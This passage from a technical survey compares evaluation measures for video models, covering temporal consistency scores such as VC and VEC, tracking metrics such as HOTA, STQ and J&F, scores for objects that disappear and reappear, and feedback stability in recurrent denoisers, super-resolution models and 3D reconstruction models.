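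Comparing a mask's outline between neighbouring frames works for a runner whose legs swing gradually, but it fails when the runner passes behind a tree. The tree cuts the visible shape in two, so the outline changes abruptly even if the mask is perfect. The DAVIS organizers found the measure too sensitive to occlusion and dropped it from later editions of their benchmark.

### Agreement over a window of frames

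A measure that compares only neighbouring frames can miss slow changes. If the label on a wall spreads from window to door over half a second, the change from one frame to the next may be small. *VSPW* (Miao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced video consistency (VC), a measure that covers a longer span of frames. The VSPW dataset has 3,536 short videos, with every pixel labelled at 15 frames per second.

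For a window of C frames, the method first finds the pixels whose true label stays the same throughout. It then computes the share of these pixels on which the predictions are also consistent:

$$VC_C = \frac{(Q'_{t+1} \cap \dots \cap Q'_{t+C}) \cap (Q_{t+1} \cap \dots \cap Q_{t+C})}{Q_{t+1} \cap \dots \cap Q_{t+C}}$$

Here Q is the map of true labels for a frame and Q′ the map of predicted labels. The window moves through the video one frame at a time, and the final score, mVC, is the average over all windows. Most studies report it for 8 and 16 frames.

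The original paper doesn't make it clear whether the predictions must also be correct. The formula intersects the predicted label maps with the true ones, which could mean that the predicted and true labels must match. But Miao and colleagues explain the measure only in terms of predictions that don't change, and their results fit this looser reading better. Their best network had an mVC of 87.86% over eight frames, but a mean IoU of only 37.82%, or 59.49% with each class weighted by its number of pixels. A network with such low IoU seems unlikely to have labelled nearly 88% of the unchanging pixels correctly in eight frames in a row.

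Later researchers use the looser reading. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Temporal Exemplar Representation Network for Video Semantic Segmentation*, point out that a model that predicts class zero everywhere would get a perfect score. They propose a stricter version, video effective consistency (VEC). For each class k, VEC computes the IoU between the pixels that truly belong to k in all C frames and the pixels that the model assigns to k in all C frames. It then averages over classes.

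Suppose 90 pixels show road and 10 show a pedestrian throughout a clip, and a model labels all 100 as road in every frame. Its VC is 100/100, or 1. The IoU is 90/100 for road and 0/10 for pedestrian, so its VEC, the average of the two, is 0.45. Xu and colleagues show a real clip with nearly the same gap, where VC is 98.1% and VEC is 43.4%.

VEC fixes the problem of steady wrong labels, but it behaves much like an accuracy score, so a single VEC figure can't show whether a model lost points by flickering or by being steadily wrong. In Xu and colleagues' results, VEC is usually within a few points of mIoU. Staying consistent for longer should be harder, and VC does fall as the window gets longer. But VEC is higher for 16 frames than for 8 with every network they report, probably because the longer window excludes more pixels near moving edges, which are the hardest to label.

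Sun, Oh and colleagues (2026) still use the looser version in *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data*, defining it as the share of pixels with unchanging true labels whose predicted labels also stay the same. On the VIPSeg dataset, their unified model was more consistent than a comparison model built on DINOv3, with a VC over four frames of 90.3% against 87.8%, but its mIoU was lower, at 46.1% against 52.8%. With classes weighted by size, the two were about equally accurate, so the unified model's extra errors were probably on rarer classes, which have little effect on VC.

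Sun and colleagues also apply the measure to numerical outputs, such as the direction a surface faces. They count a pixel as unchanging if its predicted direction turns by less than about 5.6 degrees between neighbouring frames. A prediction could therefore turn by 5 degrees per frame, or 75 degrees over 16 frames, and still count as unchanging.

VC also does not measure consistency on small moving objects. A pedestrian who is 40 pixels wide and moves 6 pixels per frame has moved 42 pixels by the eighth frame, so no pixel shows the pedestrian in all eight frames. VC therefore excludes the pedestrian, even if the model's label flickers throughout. Warped mIoU would include the pedestrian if the flow were accurate.

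The two kinds of measure can rank versions of the same model differently. Miao and colleagues built a network that uses three earlier frames to label each frame. With the three frames just before the current one, its warped mIoU was 74.12% and its mVC over eight frames was 86.31%. With the frames three, six and nine steps back, its warped mIoU fell to 70.30% but its mVC rose to 86.95%. A second version of the network showed the same pattern.

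VC also requires labels for every frame. Miao and colleagues estimate that one frame takes 10 to 15 minutes to label by hand, so a ten-second video at 15 frames per second would take at least 25 hours. They instead had people label one frame per second, used a tracking model to label the rest, and had people correct its labels. Some of the smoothness in their reference labels may therefore come from the tracking model.

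### Agreement with human judgment

A consistency score is more useful for video editing if it matches what viewers notice. Azulay, Halperin and colleagues (2021) tested this with a user study in *Temporally stable video segmentation without video annotations*. Crowd workers rated the consistency of 96 videos with segmentation masks from 1 to 5, giving nine ratings per video.

The researchers compared these ratings with two automatic measures. The first uses optical flow to warp masks between frames up to three steps apart, leaves out hidden pixels, and computes the share of the remaining pixels whose labels disagree. It divides this share by the length of the object's boundary, because most flicker happens there and large objects have longer boundaries. The second, called smoothness, measures how much the masks change when blurred over time, without correcting for motion.

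Two clips with human-drawn masks show why the correction can matter. In one, a bear walks a long way and its mask follows it precisely. In the other, a pangolin moves only a little but its mask jitters. The smoothness measure rated the pangolin's mask as steadier, while the flow-based measure correctly gave the bear's mask the better score.

Some workers confused consistency with accuracy. To identify them, Azulay and colleagues added 36 clips in which they had either trimmed pixels from the mask or made it wobble. They then discarded the ratings of workers who responded more to the trimming than to the wobble.

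The flow-based measure had a rank correlation of 0.569 with the average human rating, where 1 would mean that both ranked the videos identically. Without the division by boundary length, the correlation was 0.535. Smoothness reached 0.474, even though the researchers had chosen the amount of blur that best matched the ratings. These results support the flow-based measure as a rough guide to what people see, but they are weaker evidence that it is better than smoothness. The two measures have a correlation of 0.768 with each other, and with only 96 videos, the difference in how well they match the ratings could be due to chance.

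The correlation rose to 0.724 after the researchers removed videos on which the raters disagreed (those whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.0). The average standard deviation across all videos was 1.08, so the higher correlation probably applies to only a small part of the sample. The significance levels they report also fit a sample of about 34 videos, not 96.

In many of the videos that raters disagreed on, the mask was steady overall but very unsteady in one region or a few frames. Some raters seem to have focused on these lapses, and others on the overall impression. A measure that averages over all pixels and frames gives results closer to the second group's judgments. For a driving system, a brief lapse could matter more than the overall impression, so a measure could agree closely with viewers and still be unsuitable for safety testing.

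### Frame rate and camera motion

The same behaviour can produce very different scores at different frame rates. Suppose a label changes once per second. At 30 frames per second, it changes in 1 of every 30 pairs of neighbouring frames, a flip rate of 3.3%. At 5 frames per second, it changes in 1 of every 5 pairs, or 20%. A lower frame rate can also reduce the flip rate when errors are brief, because a test that looks at only every sixth frame will miss most single-frame flickers.

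A window with a fixed number of frames covers less time at higher frame rates. Eight frames cover about half a second in VSPW but only about a quarter of a second in video at 30 frames per second. Results are easier to compare when researchers report the time span as well as the number of frames.

Camera motion is easiest to correct when the positions of the camera and the scene are known. Even so, this correction removed only about an eighth of the label changes in the drone study *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*. The remaining changes cannot all be attributed to the model, because the correction doesn't account for moving cars or people, and errors in depth or position can cause it to match the wrong points. The test was also small, with 20 frames from each of five scenes. In three of the scenes, only about 5% of pixels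 had usable depth.

The drone study also shows that a measure can improve when its matching gets worse. Adding a depth error of 0.3% raised the average agreement score of its 20-centimeter cubes from 0.957 to 0.978, although the labels were no steadier. The score rose because the error scattered repeated observations of the same place into different cubes, leaving more cubes with only one observation, which guarantees a perfect score. The share of cubes with at least three observations fell from 22.12% to 9.81%.

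Taking more frames from the same flight has the opposite effect. In two scenes, going from 20 frames to 80 lowered the average score from 0.9805 to 0.9400. Among cubes with at least three observations, the average fell only slightly, from 0.8544 to 0.8446. Averaging only these cubes gives a much more reliable score.

The choice of measure may change which model looks steadier. On one scene, the plain flip rate was 15.73% for SegEarth-OV and 25.39% for SegFormer. But across all five scenes, in cubes with at least three observations, SegFormer's labels agreed more, with a score of 0.941 against 0.869. The agreement score counted only predictions in three broad classes, which excluded almost a third of SegFormer's labels but very few of SegEarth-OV's. This may have raised SegFormer's score by removing areas where it was less certain.

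### Scoring generated video with a segmenter

Researchers can also apply measures of label changes to generated video. They run a segmentation model on the frames and treat label changes as signs that objects are flickering or changing form. The resulting score reflects errors by the segmentation model as well as the generator.

The segmenter can cause much of the measured inconsistency. On the clean game footage that Dutson and colleagues used, DeepLabv3+ changed the class of 7.9% of pixels per frame, so a perfect generator that produced the same footage would also get that score. Heavy JPEG compression nearly tripled the rate. A generator with similar blocky patterns in its pictures could therefore seem almost three times as inconsistent, even if every object kept its shape and place.

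Running the same segmenter on real footage with similar content, motion and frame rate gives a baseline. Subtracting this baseline doesn't fully isolate the generator's errors, because the segmenter may be less consistent on generated images that differ from its training data. A second segmenter with a different design can help, since a change that appears in both outputs is more likely to be in the video. Neither segmenter will detect a car turning from red to blue, because the car's class doesn't change.

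## Measuring identity, disappearance and return in long videos

A model's outputs can agree closely from each frame to the next and still end up on the wrong object. Suppose a mask 40 pixels wide slips sideways off a football player by one pixel per frame. After correction for the player's motion, each row of the mask and the same row one frame earlier share 39 of the 41 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.95. After 40 frames, the mask has left the player completely and may cover a teammate. Identity switches are even harder to find by comparing neighboring frames. They don't affect scores based only on masks and classes, and a single switch in a 100-frame clip affects only one of the 99 pairs. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the outputs with the true identities over the whole video.

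### Counting identity switches

The oldest measure still in common use counts identity switches. It belongs to the CLEAR MOT metrics, which grew out of a 2006 workshop. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, give the formal definition. The evaluation first pairs predicted boxes with true boxes in each frame. Two boxes match if their overlap reaches a threshold, such as an IoU of 0.5, and each box can belong to only one match. A match c is an identity switch if the same object has an earlier match and the predicted number has changed since the latest one:

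$$\text{prID}(c) \neq \text{prID}(\text{prev}(c))$$

Here prID is the number the tracker assigned, and prev(c) is the object's previous match, which may be many frames back. A cyclist who rides behind a van as number 7 and reappears 40 frames later as number 12 therefore adds one identity switch.

The number of identity switches usually goes into a combined score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA). MOTA is 1 minus the sum of missed objects, false boxes and identity switches, divided by the number of true boxes. Switches hardly affect the score because the other errors are far more common. For the ten leading trackers on the MOT17 benchmark in April 2020, misses and false boxes outnumbered switches by about 99 to 1 on average.

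### HOTA

Luiten and colleagues designed HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) to give detection and identity equal weight. At an overlap threshold α, it is

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}$$

Detection accuracy, DetA, is the number of matches divided by the total number of matches, missed objects and false boxes. Association accuracy, AssA, is an average over all matches of

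$$A(c) = \frac{s}{s + m + w}$$

Here s is the count of matches with the same object and the same track number as match c, including c itself. m is the count of frames in which the tracker missed that object or gave it another track number, and w is the count of boxes in which the tracker put that track number on another object or on nothing. The final HOTA score is the average of the scores at 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95.

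Suppose a tracker finds an object in all 100 frames with a perfect box, but changes the object's number once, after frame 50. DetA is 1. Each match shares its number with half of the object's frames, so A(c) is always 50/100. AssA is therefore 0.5, and HOTA is √0.5, or about 0.71. If the change comes after frame 10 instead, the first 10 matches score 0.1 and the other 90 score 0.9. AssA is then (10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.9)/100 = 0.82, and HOTA is about 0.91.

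The table adds three other errors, all with perfect boxes in 100 frames.

| Error | Identity switches | MOTA | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number changes after frame 50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The number changes after frame 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| The number is wrong in frames 51 to 60, then correct again | 2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Two numbers alternate from frame to frame | 99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
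| One car leaves after frame 50, and a new car gets its number | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The switch count is the same for the first two errors, although the first splits the track in half and the second leaves 90% of it intact. The count is higher for a tracker that corrects its mistake after ten frames than for one that never does. It also excludes the last error, because the new car has no earlier match to compare with. Luiten and colleagues point out that a tracker could exploit this by merging the tracks of different objects.

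HOTA handles these cases better, but it gives the same score to a track whose number changes once at the midpoint and one whose number alternates every frame. This is because it measures how much of a track carries the same number, regardless of how often the track breaks. Luiten and colleagues offer a fragmentation-aware version for when breaks matter. By their formula, the midpoint change still scores 0.71, but the alternating numbers score only about 0.27. Reporting the switch count alongside HOTA would also show the difference.

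Frame rate affects MOTA but not HOTA. If an evaluation keeps only every tenth frame of the clip with the midpoint change, there is still one switch but only ten true boxes, so MOTA falls from 0.99 to 0.90 while HOTA stays at 0.71.

The score for each frame depends on later frames, which is a drawback for live systems. In the midpoint example, the tracker makes no mistake in the first 50 frames, yet each of them gets an association score of 0.5. An online version of HOTA, which compares each match only with frames up to that moment, gives the same tracker about 0.81.

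*SAM 3* uses pHOTA, a variant of HOTA, to score the tracking of objects described by a phrase. Human annotators scored only between 70.5 and 78.4 out of 100 on the paper's three sets of videos. A pHOTA score can depend much more on detection than on tracking. On one of these sets, replacing SAM 3's tracker with a simpler method lowered the score from 58.0 to 55.7, while replacing its detector lowered it to 30.1.

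### STQ

HOTA can compare masks instead of boxes, but it still needs an overlap threshold to decide what counts as a match. *STEP* (2021) introduced segmentation and tracking quality (STQ), which works on individual pixels and needs no threshold. It is for video panoptic segmentation, in which every pixel gets a class and pixels on countable objects also get an identity. STQ is the geometric mean of two scores:

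$$\text{STQ} = \sqrt{\text{AQ} \cdot \text{SQ}}$$

Segmentation quality, SQ, is the mIoU over classes and ignores identity. Association quality, AQ, ignores class:

$$\text{AQ} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{p} |p \cap g| \cdot \text{IoU}(p, g)$$

G is the set of true tracks, and |g| is the number of pixels in track g over the whole video. The inner sum covers every predicted track p that overlaps g.

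Because AQ ignores class, it does not penalize a model for correcting a label. Suppose a model first labels a van as a car, then changes the label to van while keeping the same identity. The frames with the wrong class lower SQ but not AQ. A measure that required one class per track would split this track in two, and the model would have scored better by keeping the wrong label.

If an object's mask stays the same size in all 100 frames, AQ and HOTA give the same association scores for the two switches, 0.5 and 0.82. The scores differ if the mask changes size. Suppose a car drives toward the camera and its mask covers 100 pixels in each of the first 50 frames and 900 in each of the last 50. A switch at the midpoint then puts 10% of the car's pixels under one number and 90% under the other, so AQ is 0.82. STQ therefore penalizes identity errors less in frames where an object is small and far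 away.

Earlier measures for this task missed most tracking errors. Video panoptic quality (VPQ) compares spans of at most four frames, taken five frames apart. On driving video, *STEP* tested three methods that shared the same segmentation, with a segmentation quality (SQ) of 0.71, but linked objects over time differently. Their association quality (AQ) ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, while their VPQ stayed between 0.42 and 0.44. VPQ was designed for an older dataset with only six labeled frames per clip, where nearly half of the tracks appeared in a single frame and so required no tracking. The driving videos in *STEP* have labels on every frame and run to more than 1,000 frames.

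### Region and boundary scores

Video object segmentation has its own pair of scores, J and F. J is the IoU of the predicted and true masks in a frame. F compares their outlines:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, P, is the share of the predicted outline that lies close to the true one. Recall, R, is the share of the true outline that lies close to the predicted one. The contour score, F, is the harmonic mean of P and R. Researchers average F and the region overlap score, J, over frames and objects and report the mean of the two as J&F.

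"Close" usually means within 0.8% of the image's diagonal, which is about 18 pixels in a 1,920-by-1,080 frame. This is too generous for small objects. Ding, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *MOSEv2*, show a chopstick of 955 pixels whose predicted mask doesn't overlap the true one at all, yet F is 0.91. Their modified score, Ḟ, reduces the tolerance for small objects:

$$\dot{w} = \min\left(0.008\,D,\ 0.1\sqrt{A}\right)$$

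D is the length of the frame's diagonal, and A is the object's area in pixels. The chopstick's tolerance falls to about 3 pixels, and its score falls to 0. In a 1,920-by-1,080 frame, objects larger than about 31,000 pixels keep the old tolerance. The main score of the MOSEv2 benchmark is J&Ḟ, the mean of J and Ḟ.

### Scoring absence and return

When the target is absent and the model's mask is correctly empty, the IoU is 0/0, which is undefined. By convention, such a frame usually scores 1. If the model marks even one pixel, the intersection is still empty but the union is not, so the frame scores 0. Evaluation programs have not always followed this convention. In *Questions about evaluation of disappeared object*, challenge participant xmlyqing00 (2020) reported getting 0 for correctly empty masks.

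Ding and colleagues don't state their rule for empty masks, but they warn that a model can appear to perform well by always predicting them, which implies a score of 1. Absence matters in their dataset because 61.8% of its objects disappear in at least one frame and 50.3% later return. They therefore report two scores in addition to the average over all frames:

- The disappearance score covers each unbroken stretch of frames in which the target is absent.
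- The reappearance score covers each unbroken stretch in which the target is visible again after an absence.

Neither score includes the frames before the target first disappears. Suppose a target is visible in frames 1 to 20, absent in frames 21 to 80 and visible again in frames 81 to 100. The table gives the J part of each score for three models.

| Model | All frames | Disappearance | Reappearance |
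|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the target perfectly until it disappears, but never finds it again | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the target perfectly whenever it is visible, but marks a similar object while it is absent | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs an empty mask in every frame | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

The average over all frames ranks the second model last, although it is the only one that recovers the target. The two new scores reveal the first model's failure but don't distinguish it from the third model, which never finds the target, so all three columns are needed to tell the models apart. Real systems can have equally uneven scores. In *VOS-Agent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a MOSEv2 challenge, which won with an overall score of 69.8 but scored 79.1 for disappearance and only 34.9 for reappearance.

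The new scores average over stretches before averaging over videos, so a long absence counts no more than a short one. If a target disappears for 2 frames and later for 58, and the model outputs an empty mask only during the longer absence, it is right in 97% of the absent frames but its disappearance score is 0.5.

A low reappearance score doesn't indicate which error a model made, because J is 0 both when the model leaves the mask empty after the target returns and when it follows another object. The second error is probably worse for a robot or a video editor, since the output looks like a confident track. Brief flicker can also go unnoticed, because MOSEv2 has only about five frames per second of video, and errors between those frames don't affect its scores.

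### Plotting accuracy against time

An average over all frames doesn't show when a model failed. Suppose a tracker follows its target perfectly for 90 frames and then loses it for good. Its average is 0.90 on a 100-frame video but 0.09 on a 1,000-frame video. The tracker made the same mistake both times, so the scores differ only because the videos have different lengths.

Plotting accuracy against position in the video shows such losses. Researchers express each frame's position as a percentage of the video's length and average the scores at each position over many videos. Drift produces a curve that falls toward the end. *VRIS_vip / davis2017 /metrics.py*, a copy of the evaluation code for the DAVIS benchmark, measures this fall with a single number called decay, which is the average score in the first quarter of a video minus the average score in the last quarter.

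In *Lean-SAM2*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted J&F this way for SAM 2 (an earlier version of SAM 3) and two faster versions of SAM 2, using the validation set of LVOSv2, a collection of long videos. Their own version averaged 0.824 over the whole set but scored only 0.58 to 0.60 in the last fifth of each video. If the curve and the average weight the videos equally, the first four fifths must have averaged about 0.88. The other fast version averaged 0.788 and ended below 0.54. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating errors.

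A falling curve does not establish that cause, because the later frames may be harder, with targets that are smaller or more often hidden. One way to check is to restart the tracker late in the video with a correct mask. If it is then much more accurate than the uninterrupted run on the same frames, earlier errors caused much of the decline.

The average curve also combines different kinds of failure. A late score of 0.6 could mean that every mask has become somewhat inaccurate, or that 60% of the tracks are perfect and 40% are on the wrong object. Curves for individual videos would distinguish gradual drift from sudden loss. If the horizontal axis shows the fraction of the video elapsed, the halfway point is frame 50 in a 100-frame video and frame 1,000 in a 2,000-frame one. Plotting against the number of frames since the start avoids this mismatch, but then only the longest videos contribute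 to the end of the curve, and they may be harder than the rest.

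## Feedback and stability in models that carry a state

Feedback can reduce a stateful model's accuracy late in a video, because an error in its state can carry over into later states repeatedly. Control engineers call anything whose state evolves step by step a dynamical system, and they have exact definitions of stability for it. Those definitions explain some severe failures on long recordings. They are less closely related to how steady the labels are, because a model can be stable in this sense and still flicker between labels or lose an object.

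### The state update and the output map

A recurrent video model has two parts:

$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1},\, x_t), \qquad y_t = \psi(h_t)$$

Here xₜ is the current frame and hₜ is the state, a list of numbers that the model carries forward. The state update φ combines the previous state with the current frame. The output map ψ turns the state into an output yₜ, such as a mask. In a frame-wise model, φ doesn't depend on the previous state.

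The simplest example has a state of one number, which the model multiplies by a feedback factor a before adding the input:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

If a glitch in one frame adds 1 to the state, aⁿ of it remains after n more frames, where a is the feedback. With a feedback of 0.9, the disturbance falls to about 12% of its original size after 20 frames. With 1.05, it grows about 130-fold in 100 frames but only 1.6-fold over a ten-frame training clip, so a model can do well throughout training and still fail many frames into a longer video.

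### Boundedness and contraction

Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020) use two definitions of stability in *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*. One is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability, which means that inputs within fixed limits always produce outputs within fixed limits. Pixel values always have limits, so a video model is BIBO stable if its output cannot grow without limit.

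Contraction is stricter. It requires a constant L below 1 such that, for any two states h and h′ and any frame x,

$$\|\phi(h, x) - \phi(h', x)\| \le L\,\|h - h'\|$$

If two copies of the model start in different states but see the same video, their states therefore get closer with every frame. The smallest L that satisfies the condition is the Lipschitz constant of the update, which in the one-number example is the absolute value of a.

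Contraction implies boundedness. Let M be the largest state that the update can produce from a state of zero, over all possible frames. M is finite because pixel values have limits and φ is continuous. Starting from hₜ₋₁ instead of zero changes the result by at most L times the size of hₜ₋₁, so

$$\|h_t\| \le L\,\|h_{t-1}\| + M \le L^t\,\|h_0\| + \frac{M}{1-L}$$

With L = 0.9 and M = 1, a state that starts at zero cannot exceed 10, however long the video runs. If the output map is continuous, the output is bounded too.

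A bounded state can still be unstable. For example, an update might double the state, add the input and limit the result to the range from −1 to 1. The state is then always bounded, but with an input of zero, a state of 0.001 reaches 1 after ten frames, and a state of −0.001 reaches −1. If the sign of the state determined the label, a tiny disturbance could permanently decide the label.

### A denoiser that failed without warning

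The best-known demonstration of runaway feedback in video comes from denoising, which removes camera noise from a picture. Tanay and colleagues retrained a recurrent denoiser from 2018 on seven-frame clips and ran it on four videos of 1,600 frames each, a little over a minute per video. On all four, it worked normally for 200 to 1,500 frames, then failed suddenly and permanently. Colored blotches appeared in random places and grew until they covered the picture.

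The researchers measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the output with the clean video in decibels (dB). Each extra 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller. Good denoisers scored around 35 dB in these tests. After the failures, the score was below 0 dB, which means the error was larger than if every pixel had gone from black to white.

Tanay and colleagues built six recurrent denoisers and ran each on about two and a half hours of video, resetting the state after every failure. Three of the six were unstable. The most fragile, VResNet-feat, usually failed within 29 to 75 frames, and it failed even on a still title card, so motion wasn't necessary. Another, VDnCNN-feat, ran for more than 5,709 frames before failing in a tenth of its failures, and it processed two of the four 1,600-frame videos without failing. A one-minute test could easily have missed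 its instability.

Testing on long recordings is a slow and unreliable way to find such failures, so the researchers also searched for inputs that cause them. They started with 81 small frames of random pixels and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the value of one output pixel in the middle frame. The search alters only inputs that affect the chosen pixel, so the result also shows how far back the model's memory reaches. In the unstable models, very early frames still had an effect, and the output kept growing to the end of the sequence. In the stable models, the effect covered a limited span, about 17 frames in one example.

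The search and the long recording agreed on all six models. Finding a sequence that makes the output diverge shows that a model is unstable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Limiting how much each layer can stretch

To guarantee contraction, a designer needs a limit on L. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Between layers, these networks use a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and never increases the distance between two inputs. For a plain stack of layers with weights W₁ to W_l, the Lipschitz constant therefore can't exceed the product of the norms:

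$$L \le \|W_1\| \cdot \|W_2\| \cdots \|W_l\|$$

The product of the layer norms can greatly overestimate L. The layers in the six denoisers had norms of around 6, which over ten layers would allow a stretch factor of about 60 million. Stable and unstable models looked alike by this measure, so it couldn't be used to tell whether a finished model was stable. It is more useful during training, where Tanay and colleagues tried two ways of limiting it.

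The hard constraint keeps every layer's norm below 1, so the product of the norms is also below 1. The soft constraint allows a norm of 2 but pushes each layer to stretch inputs in only a few directions. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and shrinks vertical ones to 0.3 of their size, and the next does the opposite. The product of the norms is 4, yet the two layers together shrink every difference to 0.6 of its size. Trained layers may not complement each other this way, so the soft constraint doesn't guarantee stability.

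The researchers applied both to VResNet-feat and compared them with simply scaling down the state before each update.

| Version of VResNet-feat | PSNR on the seventh frame | Failures in 2.5 hours of video | Guaranteed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 35.74 dB | Yes | No |
| State multiplied by 0.55 | 34.62 dB | None | No |
| Hard constraint | 35.31 dB | None | Yes, if every norm is below 1 |
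| Soft constraint | 35.59 dB | None | No |

The PSNR column comes from seven-frame clips, which end before the unconstrained model collapses. The hard constraint lowers PSNR by 0.43 dB, or about 10% more squared error, and the soft constraint lowers it by about a third as much. The tested version of the hard constraint set the norms to exactly 1. The product rule doesn't strictly guarantee stability at that value, because a constant input accumulates forever when the feedback is exactly 1. The rule also doesn't directly cover this network's shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output.

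Training on longer clips did not by itself ensure stability. Tanay and colleagues trained a much smaller model on clips of up to 56 frames, and even the version trained on the longest clips was unstable. Resetting the state every few frames would stop errors from building up, but quality would drop after each reset and the picture could visibly flicker.

### Super-resolution in nearly still scenes

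A year later, in *Stable Long-Term Recurrent Video Super-Resolution*, Chiche, Woiselle and colleagues (2021) found similar failures in models that increase the resolution of video. They trained most of their models on ten-frame clips and tested them on four videos of 172 to 379 frames, in which the camera and most of the scene barely moved. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels near the start and end of these videos.

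| Model | First 50 frames | Last 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence, three input frames | 32.20 | 32.07 |
| RLSP, an existing recurrent model | 33.08 | 30.57 |
| RLSP with the soft constraint | 32.45 | 29.98 |
| RLSP with the hard constraint | 30.98 | 30.95 |
| MRVSR, their own model | 32.80 | 32.62 |

RLSP starts out better than the model without recurrence but ends up worse. Chiche and colleagues explain that training on short clips rewards a model for adding fine detail quickly. In a still scene, that detail is repeatedly fed back into the model and grows into false texture. Strong motion prevents this, because old detail no longer fits the new picture and the model discards it. Security cameras often film nearly still scenes for hours, so their footage would be especially prone to this failure.

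The soft constraint, which had worked for denoising, didn't stop the divergence here. The hard constraint did, but it blurred the picture, because sharpening requires a network to amplify small differences. Only the feedback loop has to contract for the state to remain bounded, so MRVSR places unconstrained layers before and after a contractive update. This design lowered quality on a standard set of short videos, where MRVSR scored 26.90 dB and RLSP 27.46 dB.

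### Why a stable state can still flicker

All of this evidence comes from image restoration. Neither study tested a model that segments, detects or tracks objects, and the results don't apply directly to such models.

Bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability does not rule out flicker. Class probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so a segmentation model that switches a car's label in every frame is still BIBO stable. Bounded outputs can also hide a diverging state. Tanay and colleagues point out that squeezing an unstable denoiser's output into a fixed range would technically make it BIBO stable, but the output would get stuck at the limits. A segmentation model with a diverging state could similarly give valid probabilities that no longer depend on the scene.

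Contraction limits how long a disturbance lasts, but not how close the state is to a decision threshold. Suppose a model keeps nine tenths of its old score for a car and adds a tenth of the new evidence:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

This is a contraction with L = 0.9. If noise makes the evidence alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, the state eventually alternates between about 0.495 and 0.505. It changes by only about 0.01 per frame, but with a threshold of 0.5 the car appears in one frame and disappears in the next. The threshold makes the output map discontinuous, and no constraint on the state update can change that.

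### Old errors and old evidence fade together

Contraction also makes the state lose information about earlier frames, which matters more for tracking than for denoising. Suppose two videos differ only in the color of a cyclist's jacket. Once the cyclist rides behind a van, the frames are identical in both videos until the cyclist reappears. If the state update shrinks differences to 0.9 of their size per frame, less than 1% of the difference between the two states remains after the cyclist has been hidden for 50 frames. An output map could amplify the remaining difference, but it would also amplify noise of the same size.

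A feedback of 0.99 would preserve about 60% of the difference over those 50 frames. It would also leave 82% of an error after 20 frames, compared with 12% at 0.9. With a fixed feedback, a model can't both discard errors quickly and keep evidence for a long time.

A gate avoids the fixed rate by changing how much of the old state the model keeps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, uses the update

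$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot n_t$$

The new content nₜ lies between −1 and 1. The gate zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each number in the state, and ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. Every update is a weighted average of old and new content, so the state can't grow without bound. A gate near 1 preserves the state almost unchanged, which could carry a cyclist's features through a long occlusion. Such a gate would preserve an error just as well, and at exactly 1 the update no longer contracts.

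### Running models beyond their training length

Recent work on long videos has dealt more with lost information than with exploding states. Much of it concerns CUT3R, a recurrent model that estimates the camera's path and the 3D shape of a scene. In *TTT3R*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that CUT3R, trained mostly on 64-frame sequences, gets much worse over hundreds of frames because each update favors the new frame over the stored history. They weighted the updates by how well the new frame matched the state, which roughly halved the error in the estimated camera path. They say this reduces forgetting but does not solve it.

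Ren, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the State Update Gate for Long-Sequence Recurrent 3D Reconstruction*, found that those weights had a median of 0.31 and that their average hardly changed from frame to frame. Each update therefore keeps about 69% of the old state, and the memory lasts roughly three frames. After 100 frames, the first frame's contribution is about 10⁻¹⁶ of its original size.

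Ren and colleagues instead made the model write less to its memory when a frame looks like the one before it. With completely redundant frames, this extends that memory to about 60 frames. On 1,000-frame indoor recordings, the change halved the error in the camera's path but raised the rotation error by 17%. On the KITTI driving videos, the average path error fell by 36%, although it rose on four of the eleven drives.

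A rule that updates the state more when the input is novel may be less suited to occlusion. A bus passing in front of a cyclist changes the picture a lot, so the model would update its state most when the cyclist's features should be preserved. *TTSA3R* (2026), another method that updates the state selectively, gets worse under severe occlusion.

Other papers support the diagnosis. *MeMix* (2026) attributes the decline to rewriting the whole state at every step, so it updates only part of the state each time. Its tests don't extend to thousands of frames. *SSR* (2026) improves CUT3R on longer inputs by adding earlier context back in. These papers study closely related models, so their agreement is weaker evidence about recurrent video models in general.

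States can also become unfamiliar without becoming too large. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied language models, many of them state-space models, whose update is linear in the old state:

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

Aₜ determines how much of the state remains, and Bₜ determines how the new input enters it. Some of these models failed on text longer than their training examples. The researchers attribute this to long inputs producing kinds of states that never occurred in training. They trained the models further, starting most sequences from the final state of an unrelated one. Models originally trained on 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) could then handle 128,000, after extra training equal to about 0.1% of the original amount.

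The repaired models had larger states than the originals at almost every position, so size alone wasn't the problem, and checking whether the states stayed bounded would not have revealed it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested only text, so it is not yet known whether the same fix works as well for video.

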